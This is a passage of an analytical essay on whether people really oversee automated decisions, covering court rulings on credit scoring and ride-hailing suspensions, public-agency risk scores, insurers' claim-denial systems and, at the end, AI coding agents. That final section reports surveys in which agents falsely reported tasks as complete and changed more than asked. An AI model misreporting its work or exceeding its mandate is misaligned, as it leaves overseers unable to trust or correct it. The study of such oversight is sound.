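The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, because it would have decided nothing. The bank could not explain the scoring either, because banks generally do not have that information. Main Finance had the same problem, because its own managers did not know CleverLoan's algorithms.

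The ruling did not settle OQ's case. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role and, if so, whether an exception applied.

This is in effect a legal test for real authority. The bank has the formal right to lend to someone with a low score, but that right does not settle the matter if the bank hardly ever uses it. The same would presumably hold for officials who may overrule a risk score. Oddly, the test makes SCHUFA's legal duties depend on how its customers behave, since a score can be a decision when SCHUFA sells it to a bank that always follows it, but only information when the buyer gives it little weight.

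The German court's finding about "almost all cases" is close to an override rate. Neither measure shows whether the banks' staff studied the files before refusing. The CJEU set no percentage and did not explain how to tell a bank that reaches its own decisions from one that follows the score.

### Reviewers who add nothing

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every automated result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this defense in April 2023, in linked cases London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, ending their income from the app. It said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible fraud.

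WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the cases, reports that Uber never heard the drivers' side and failed to show that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The judges therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). WageIndicator's summary ends by saying that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts its own account of the judges' reasoning.

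*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, cites European guidelines that require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, as the UK regulator's test does. Main Finance's consultants would fail this test because they cannot change the bank's decisions. If the bank relies on contract or consent to justify CleverLoan, it has to offer rejected applicants access to someone who can. Neither study of the bank mentions such a person.

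Together, the two rulings make it harder to disguise who or what decides. A score can count as the decision even if a bank later signs the refusal, and an employee's approval does not count if it is only a formality.

Regulators still enforce Article 22, though slowly. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over driver suspensions between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, gives the reason as the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations and would appeal.

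A regulator can more easily show that nobody reviewed a decision than that a review was only a formality. To prove a review was a formality, the regulator would need to know what the reviewers could see, how long they spent and whether they ever changed a result. In Amsterdam, it was Uber that could not provide convincing evidence of a real review.

### Influence that falls short of a decision

The Amsterdam judges limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that in many situations a person makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role. Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information although the decision was not fully automated. The SCHUFA judgment, issued eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, covers situations where a person makes the final decision only if the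 score plays a determining role.

In the consumer goods firm's recruitment, software can have a large influence that neither test covers. The firm's rejections of low-scoring applicants look like solely automated decisions, as in the UK regulator's hiring example. A senior manager's choice among the remaining candidates does not look solely automated, even though software selected them and the report supplies her questions and benchmarks.

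Defaults, which take effect unless somebody changes them, can work in a similar way. The pediatric radiologists mostly overrode the bone age that their AI tool had entered in the draft report. A less confident or more hurried doctor might leave the number unchanged, and the signed report would look the same as one she had thought through.

Summaries may be the hardest form of influence to detect. Suppose a loan officer reads AI summaries of 100 applications, thinks carefully about each and refuses 30, but would have approved 10 of those if the summaries had mentioned the applicants' recent pay raises. Her review was not symbolic, because she had the authority, competence and time to decide differently, and she had no score to follow. The omissions still determined the result for those ten applicants, even though the bank could truthfully tell them that a person had made the decision.

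Article 22 needs a threshold, because nearly every office decision now involves some software, and few people would want the law to cover a spreadsheet. A threshold such as a "determining role" works best for a score that settles almost every case and poorly for a tool that changes one outcome in ten, even if the tool affects far more people in total. To find the people affected by such a tool, a bank would have to give some officers the full files and others the summaries, then compare their decisions.

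## Risk scores in public agencies: officials who may overrule but often do not

The loan consultants at Main Finance had lost the right to change a refusal. Police officers in Spain, job center clerks in Poland and child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept the right to overrule their software. The Spanish officers and Polish clerks seldom did. The Allegheny workers overruled the software's firmest instruction about a third of the time, although they needed a supervisor's approval.

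### Spain: a level that officers may only raise

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate how likely a man is to attack his current or former partner again. By January 2025, the police had used it for more than 7 million assessments, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which sets out the current rules.

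When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form about the attack, the man and her circumstances. The software adds up the weights assigned to the risk factors present and compares the total with fixed cut-offs. In a version developed with data from 2015 and 2016, a total of 21 meant low risk and 22 meant medium. Each level obliges the police to take certain protective measures.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, describes how the developers chose those cut-offs. They wanted to miss few dangerous cases at the bottom of the scale, to place most serious cases at medium or above, and to match the number of women at each level to the resources available for protecting them. A woman's level therefore depended partly on police capacity, but an officer who saw "low" on the screen could not tell this. The developers had partly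 decided who would get protection before any officer met the woman.

An officer who thinks the level is too low can raise it at the end of the assessment, citing signs that the form does not cover, but nobody may lower it. Raising a level takes little effort but creates work afterward. Under the current rules, for example, the police must reassess a medium-risk case within 30 days and a high-risk case within seven.

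According to Eticas, officers keep the computed level in 95 percent of cases. This figure comes from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, so it predates the cut-offs described above and the 2019 revision of the form. At one point in the audit, Eticas instead gives it as 95 percent of officers, which is a different claim. Nobody appears to have published a newer rate, so the figure is best read as a sign that overrides were rare in the system's early years.

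Eticas concludes that officers were handing their judgment over to the system. That may be right, but a low override rate has several possible explanations, including one specific to VioGén. Officers could only raise the level, so the 95 percent includes any cases in which they thought it was too high. Officers also fill in the form, so an officer worried about a woman could influence her level by how he answered a question when the answer was unclear, and this would not be counted as an override.

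### What outsiders could learn about VioGén

Eticas offered to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry never gave it access to the data. The group instead used public records of women killed by their partners and interviews with women, arranged with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas' summary of the findings, reports that 80 percent of the women interviewed described problems with VioGén and only 35 percent knew their risk level. Women who reach a survivors' organization may have had worse experiences than most, so these percentages cannot be generalized to everyone in the system.

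Two years later, the government still had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén worked or let outsiders audit the algorithm, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

The computed risk level also reaches officials who had no part in the assessment. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes the case of Itziar P., which the police rated as low risk. She asked a judge to stop her children's father from seeing them. The judge had full authority to grant the request but refused, partly because of the police estimate. Seven months later, the father killed both girls.

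AlgorithmWatch reports a series of killings in cases rated low risk. These killings show how serious an error can be, but not how often the system is wrong. In 2021, 87 percent of active cases were in the two lowest risk levels, so some killings would occur there even if the system ranked women's risk well. The ministry would have to compare officers' own estimates with the computed levels to find out whether officers would have done better alone.

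The new rules took effect on June 30, 2025, along with a rebuilt system called VioGén-2. The rules abolish the lowest level, "no appreciable risk", because some women given that label later suffered serious attacks. Officers must now tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it, and keep proof that they did so. The Ministerio del Interior says the system does not use machine learning and its cut-offs do not change as it runs.

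The officer's position has changed less. The rules state that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not he agrees with the system. An earlier official manual, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de Procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (2020), likewise described the assessment as an aid to the professional's decision. But the officer still may not lower a level, so he must keep the computed level even if he considers it too high.

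### Poland: three profiles for the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk at a computer interviewed each person. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each piece of information was worth 0 to 8 points, and the total determined the profile.

The questions sounded open but had fixed answers. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, one question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work, and the clerk had to choose one of 22 answers. Even if someone had a sick parent, no car and an outdated qualification, the clerk could choose only one. The software put 2 percent of people in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

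In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling shut many people out of active labor market programs, such as training and subsidized jobs, and deprived them of a right of appeal. A clerk's willingness to change the profile was therefore one of the few protections against a bad result.

Clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that campaigned against the scheme and drew on official statistics from its early period. The group attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. The first two are reasons to leave a profile alone even if it looks wrong, while a clerk who believed the computer was objective would not have looked for errors at all.

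The clerks may have had more influence than that figure suggests, because they chose which of the 22 answers fitted what a person had told them. But the ministry had set the possible answers and the points for each. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, a study of the values built into the scoring, describes such tools as governing people from a distance while appearing merely technical. Much of the real authority over who got help had moved from the job centers to the officials who wrote the scoring rules.

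Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the profiling scheme, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute what data the job centers could collect, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The ruling did not depend on whether clerks used their right to change the result. The government then abandoned profiling.

### Allegheny County: when the screen showed the wrong score

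Workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of neglect or abuse, which means sending someone to investigate the family. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child, the tool uses public records, such as those on earlier welfare contacts, criminal justice and behavioral health, to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home and how likely someone is to report the family again. It converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the household.

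If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the case gets the label "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

For a while, the tool showed some wrong scores. A fault in its database queries returned zeros in place of the correct values, so a family's past involvement with child welfare might not count. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one shown. The fault created a rare natural experiment, since no agency could ethically show false scores on purpose in real child abuse cases. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

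The tool did influence the workers' choices. They screened in about 45 percent of reports before and after its introduction, probably because the county already investigated as many as it could, but they chose different ones. Among reports that should have received the mandatory label under a correct calculation, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent.

They did not follow the screen blindly either. They overrode it by not investigating 34 percent of the cases it labeled mandatory. The override rate rose to 43 percent among cases where the label was a mistake.

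Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. This is the clearest evidence that they did not rely on the score alone, because they would then have treated both groups alike. Investigators, who visited the families afterward, also opened a case far more often when the displayed score had been too low.

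Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the very top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. An inflated score can lead to a needless investigation, and workers gave families much less protection against that.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measure a score's error by its distance from what the model would have calculated with the right data. Their results show that workers could make up for missing information, but cannot show whether workers recognized cases in which a correctly calculated score still misstated the family's risk. Workers may also have reached sensible decisions without realizing that the score was wrong, because they had the caller's account and could still open the original records.

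### Race and the tool on its own

Cheng and colleagues (2022) concluded that the tool, deciding by itself, would have produced a much larger gap between Black and white children than the workers did. The county then told them that it used a different dataset for its own analyses, and they repeated their calculations with it. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents both sets of results side by side. The first three rows of this table give the researchers' corrected figures, and the last row follows from their counts of mandatory cases.

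| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high-risk cases (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory cases only (simulated) | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Some of the difference between the tool's 17.9-point gap and the workers' 7.1-point gap could come from investigating more families. The simulated rule selects 58 percent of all children for investigation, whereas workers investigated about 47 percent of the Black and white children in the data. But a rule limited to mandatory cases would select only about a quarter of children and still have a gap of 11.7 points. The workers' gap is therefore probably smaller than the tool alone would produce at a realistic workload.

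Racial disparities were almost the same with the tool as before it. That finding means that the workers kept the tool from widening the gap, not that the gap narrowed when the tool arrived.

The correction did overturn another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, at 51.0 percent versus 46.5 percent. With the new data, the workers were slightly more accurate, at 50.4 percent versus 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that workers are not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, so accuracy in predicting those outcomes is a poor test of the workers' judgment.

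Other evidence suggests a score can sometimes help correct workers' errors. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. A low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Workers and tools can evidently each offset some of the other's errors, and counting overrides would not show this.

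### Why Allegheny's workers overruled more often

| System | What an override took | How often officials overrode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VioGén | An officer's own judgment, upward only, with more protection work to follow | About 5% of cases, from a 2014 source |
| Polish profiling | A clerk's time, and possibly trouble with a supervisor | Under 1%, from the scheme's early period |
| Allegheny screening tool | A supervisor's approval | 34% of cases labeled mandatory |

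The override rates are not strictly comparable, because Allegheny's covers only the cases with the firmest recommendation, while the other two cover everyone. Still, the agency with the most explicit hurdle to overrides has the highest rate, so paperwork alone cannot explain why officials elsewhere deferred to the software.

Workload is a better explanation. A Spanish officer who raises a level gives the police more to do, whereas an Allegheny worker who closes a mandatory case saves the county an investigation it may not have the staff for. Pressure on resources therefore favors accepting the computed level in Spain and overruling the label in Allegheny. If this explanation is right, some of Allegheny's overrides reflect a shortage of investigators rather than an independent judgment about the child. But a shortage would not explain why workers overruled wrong labels more often than right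 ones.

Whether officials overrule a tool also depends on what they know. The Allegheny workers had the caller's story and the same records as the tool, and they had learned to screen calls before it existed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they were informed superiors, so they could make real use of their right to overrule. Polish clerks also met the person they were assessing, but they had little time to use what they learned. Needing a supervisor's approval may even have helped the Allegheny workers overrule the tool, since it gave them a recognized way to disagree and someone to share the responsibility.

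### Can a right to overrule make matters worse?

Ben Green thinks governments put far too much faith in officials' right to overrule algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

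His first objection is that people are mostly bad at the job these policies give them. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as the matches were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. Explanations of an algorithm's advice don't reliably help, since they can make people trust wrong advice more.

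Green's second objection is that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it reassures the public about a tool that an agency could not otherwise defend and gives the agency's leaders someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, even though the chief and the companies had chosen to put an unreliable tool into use.

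VioGén fits this account well. A Spanish law requires oversight, including audits, of fully automated decisions by public bodies. The law does not cover VioGén because an officer has the final say, although officers seem to have overruled its scores in only about one case in 20. When a woman rated low risk is killed, the rules also treat the decision as the officer's, even though the developers set the cut-offs.

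The Allegheny case is harder to reconcile with Green's first objection. Green mentions the study of the faulty scores in half a sentence and sets it against contrary evidence from other fields. The study deserves more weight because it concerns trained officials making real decisions, while much of the research he relies on comes from experiments with simulated judgments.

The Allegheny evidence also bears on a contradiction Green finds in the reasoning of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing, but upheld one man's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. Green says there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any decision. But a score can influence officials without dictating what they decide. Allegheny's workers changed many decisions because of the tool and still overruled it in many others, and they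 were more likely to overrule it when it was wrong.

His second objection holds up better. In 2019, Allegheny County cited its workers' discretion as a reason to expect few harmful effects from the tool, which is the kind of reassurance Green objects to. Workers compensated for the faulty scores in thousands of individual decisions, but there is no sign that this alerted anyone to the fault. And if workers have to keep correcting a tool so that racial disparities don't grow, Green would reasonably ask why the county doesn't fix the tool. The county did see a modest gain in the share of investigated reports that led to services, which rose from 18 to 21 percent, but other changes over the same period could have contributed to it.

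Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win approval after public review. Allegheny's experience supports this proposal as much as it counts against his pessimism, because it shows that agencies can get such evidence. They would also need to update it. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers who had learned to screen calls without a score, using data that end in December 2017, and they ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

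## Insurance claim reviews: when targets make disagreement costly

Allegheny County made its hotline workers ask a supervisor before they overruled the screening tool. Managers can also discourage disagreement without restricting it, by measuring how fast people work or how far their decisions depart from a prediction. Reports on two large US health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealthcare, describe both kinds of measurement.

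### Who has to review a denial

US health insurers pay only for care they consider medically necessary. They may check this before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a facility, or when the bill arrives. Prior authorization is especially common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the federal insurance program for people 65 and over. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care.

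These insurers received more than 46 million prior authorization requests in 2022 and refused about 7.4 percent of them in whole or in part, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Patients appealed fewer than 10 percent of the refusals. The report focuses on post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation people need after leaving the hospital. A stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 on average in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home visits.

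Insurers may let software approve a request, but they told Senate staff that only physicians issue final denials on medical grounds. ProPublica reported that in many states, an insurer's doctors must review a claim before the company rejects it for medical reasons. UnitedHealthcare promises in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will make the decisions.

Regulators and lawmakers have since added rules. Under federal regulations for 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that software could help predict a patient's length of stay, but that the prediction alone could not justify ending coverage. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, reserves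 judgments of medical necessity for licensed clinicians. Under these rules, employers still decide how many cases a clinician gets and how to rate her work.

### Cigna: a list and an electronic signature

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", used rule-based matching, not machine learning. A Cigna team listed the tests and procedures that the company would accept for particular illnesses, and a computer compared claims with the list.

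ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the routine in 2023, based on internal records and interviews with former employees. If the procedure on a claim did not match the diagnosis, the system marked the claim for denial. The claim then went in a batch to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims, who signed the whole batch electronically without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

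According to the records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims without checking them, because a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as the test itself. The list made these claims cheap to refuse. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They expected "a negative customer experience" but added the test anyway. In effect, they had decided those claims in advance, although a medical director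 would still sign each denial.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

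Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after patients had received care, so nobody went without it. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse unneeded or harmful care, which he said Cigna had every right to do.

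Muney's defense is partly convincing. If a procedure plainly makes no sense for a diagnosis, a doctor may add nothing by reading the file. ProPublica does not report how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and it could not establish how many claims the system approved. But even a good list would not satisfy a law that requires a doctor to judge each case. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

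Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica reports no quota and no penalty for being slow, but a doctor who opened every file would have stood out.

### nH Predict: a forecast with a margin

UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, bought naviHealth in May 2020. naviHealth manages post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient with similar people who have stayed in skilled nursing facilities. It estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy she will need, how long she will stay and where she will go next.

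Patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, and the company described its review process in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and accompanying sworn statements. About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. They may approve more days but may not refuse them. A coordinator who cannot establish that more care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who alone may deny coverage. The tool helps coordinators choose the date of the next review, though the company says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment and that it does not use the tool to deny care.

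Even by the company's account, the review date gives the tool some control over when a case is considered. A doctor can end coverage only after a coordinator refers the case, so an early review date can lead to an early denial.

The reported targets would make the forecast much more powerful. In *Denied by AI*, a summary of its own investigation published by the Online Journalism Awards, the health news outlet STAT reported that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees had to follow the projections almost exactly or risk losing their jobs. UnitedHealth and naviHealth had told STAT the algorithm was "merely a guide".

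Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each, or 850 days in all. A 1 percent margin on that total is 8.5 days. If one patient needs nine extra days, the group will exceed the margin unless other patients leave early. The coordinator could still approve those days, but each approval would make the next one harder.

Such a target would also hide the tool's mistakes. If coordinators keep stays close to the forecast, the forecast will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave. The data for later forecasts could then include those stays, and a patient who left because her coverage ended might look the same in that data as one who had recovered.

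### What the evidence establishes

In the patients' case against UnitedHealth, Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats STAT's account, alleging that the company had the 1 percent target and disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the forecasts. The lawsuit relied on STAT's article for the claim about discipline, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, so it is not independent confirmation. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denied the whole paragraph containing both allegations. The company told Healthcare Dive in 2023 that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

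At least one doctor seems to have relied on a forecast. The STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained records on a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the tool's estimate of 16.6 days when arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The case shows that a forecast could become part of the medical argument for a denial, though one case at another insurer cannot establish what UnitedHealthcare's doctors usually did.

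UnitedHealth's court papers leave a similar possibility open for admissions. A naviHealth vice president stated under oath that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for admission to a medical director. The company says in its memorandum that medical directors never relied on the tool to refuse such requests, but the passage it cites from the sworn statement does not include that claim.

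The Senate report has the best figures on denials, although they do not isolate the tool's effect. UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7 percent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the denial rate rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent. The company's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

These figures cover requests for admission, but the reported target was for the length of stays after admission. naviHealth also took over more of the work in 2021, and UnitedHealthcare was testing a separate model for sorting requests. According to minutes of an internal meeting, denials rose in early tests of that model because reviewers were finding evidence they had previously missed. Some of the additional denials may therefore have been correct.

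Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports that the patients also allege a 90 percent error rate for nH Predict. Successful appeals could not establish that rate. If patients appeal 10 of every 100 denials and win 9, the insurer was wrong at least 9 times, but the 90 denials that were not appealed remain unexamined.

| Claim | Source | Standing in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nH Predict estimates length of stay and helps schedule reviews | UnitedHealth's sworn statements | The company confirms it |
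| A medical director cited a forecast before a denial | Records that STAT obtained, from another insurer's patient | naviHealth did not answer STAT directly |
| Refusals of post-acute care more than doubled | UnitedHealthcare's data in the Senate report | The figures do not show the cause |
| Managers set a 1 percent target | STAT's reporting, repeated in the lawsuit | UnitedHealth denies it |
| The company disciplined and fired staff who deviated | The lawsuit; STAT reported pressure and threats of dismissal | UnitedHealth denies it |
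| The tool has a 90 percent error rate | The lawsuit | UnitedHealth denies it |

No court has yet decided any of the disputed points. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In September, the court had not yet certified the case as a class action, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) gave the patients until October 14 to disclose their expert witnesses.

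UnitedHealth also argued that it need not hand over the performance measures for care coordinators, because coordinators cannot deny coverage. In its March order, the court disagreed and required the company to produce records on coordinators' evaluations, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. A target for coordinators could influence denials even if no doctor had a target, because coordinators choose which cases the doctors see and when.

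### How targets move authority to managers

Cigna's medical directors were in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, because a doctor who spends a second on a claim learns nothing about the patient. When a real check would take minutes, a much shorter average time per decision is a useful warning sign.

A deviation target constrains even people who know enough to disagree. A care coordinator can talk to the patient and the nursing staff, and may be certain that the patient cannot yet manage the stairs at home. Coordinators kept the formal right to approve more days, but if STAT's account is correct, managers put the jobs of those who used it too often at risk.

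In both cases, much of the real authority moved to people. Cigna's officials decided which tests went on the list. At naviHealth, the forecast was based on patterns in earlier patients' stays, but managers would have determined how binding it was. A margin of 20 percent instead of 1 would have left coordinators far more discretion with the same forecasts. Managers could make that change without altering the software or anyone's job description.

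Pressure on reviewers may not require software. According to the Senate report, Humana, another large insurer, held training sessions in late 2021 that stressed the high cost of long-term acute care hospitals and taught reviewers how to explain denials. Its denial rate for those hospitals was 54 percent higher in 2022 than in 2020. The Senate staff found no evidence showing how much Humana used automation to deny requests. Humana had also relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, so part of the increase may have been a return to normal.

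### Who takes the blame

Clinicians still sign the denials even when they have less influence over the decisions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organization behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

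Van Terheyden's denial letter carried a medical director's name, and ProPublica published that name and two others with the number of claims each doctor had denied. The letter did not name the officials who had chosen the tests on the list. A doctor's signature can also help an insurer. UnitedHealth's main defense is that only physicians deny coverage, so their signatures serve as evidence that the software did not decide.

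The comparison with Elish's operators is imperfect. A pilot in a failing aircraft has seconds to respond, whereas Cigna's medical directors signed batches month after month and could have objected to the practice. The companies have also drawn some of the blame. Patients have sued Cigna in California and UnitedHealth in Minnesota, and the companies are defending how they organized the reviews.

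## Coding and research agents: from approving each step to watching the results

Cigna and UnitedHealth designed the routines their clinicians used to review claims. Programmers who use AI agents have more say over how closely they check the work, and can usually approve every step, let the agent run unattended, or stop it at any point. Many no longer approve individual steps, and in August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made an automated check the default on several subscription plans for its coding agent, Claude Code.

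A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. A person describes a goal, the agent plans and acts, and the person approves steps along the way, reviews the result or intervenes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical session has about four such rounds. Each instruction leads to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Checking a whole session would therefore mean reviewing some 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words.

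This way of working has spread fast. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 59 percent in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development.

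### Where an agent makes decisions

Anthropic had an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

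Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. However, decisions about how to build something can limit what people can build. Choosing a programming language counts as an execution decision, but a team may have to use that language for years. The percentages also give every decision the same weight, and a model that reads a transcript will probably miss alternatives that neither the person nor the agent mentioned.

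Users may also make a planning decision by choosing from a list that the agent wrote. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). This gives the agent some agenda control, because the user may never learn of an approach it left out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they take plans seriously. Developers are also most cautious at this stage. Of the 203 whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 34 percent gave agents high autonomy in planning, compared with 53 percent in testing.

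Design choices are harder to supervise because they are scattered through the code. In the same survey, 54 percent of developers had stepped in because an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51 percent because it changed more than they had asked it to. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. An unwanted design choice that reviewers miss becomes part of the program, and later plans have to work around it.

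An agent's report on its own work can determine whether anyone checks the work further. Forty-one percent of the developers often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Only 20 percent logged or audited agents' actions, so most had little besides the finished code to check a report against.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions an example from Anthropic. Claude diagnosed a fault in a software pipeline, repaired it, tested the fix, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had formal authority over the deployment. But unless she investigated the fault herself, she would know little beyond the agent's diagnosis and test results, much like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

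### Approving less and interrupting more

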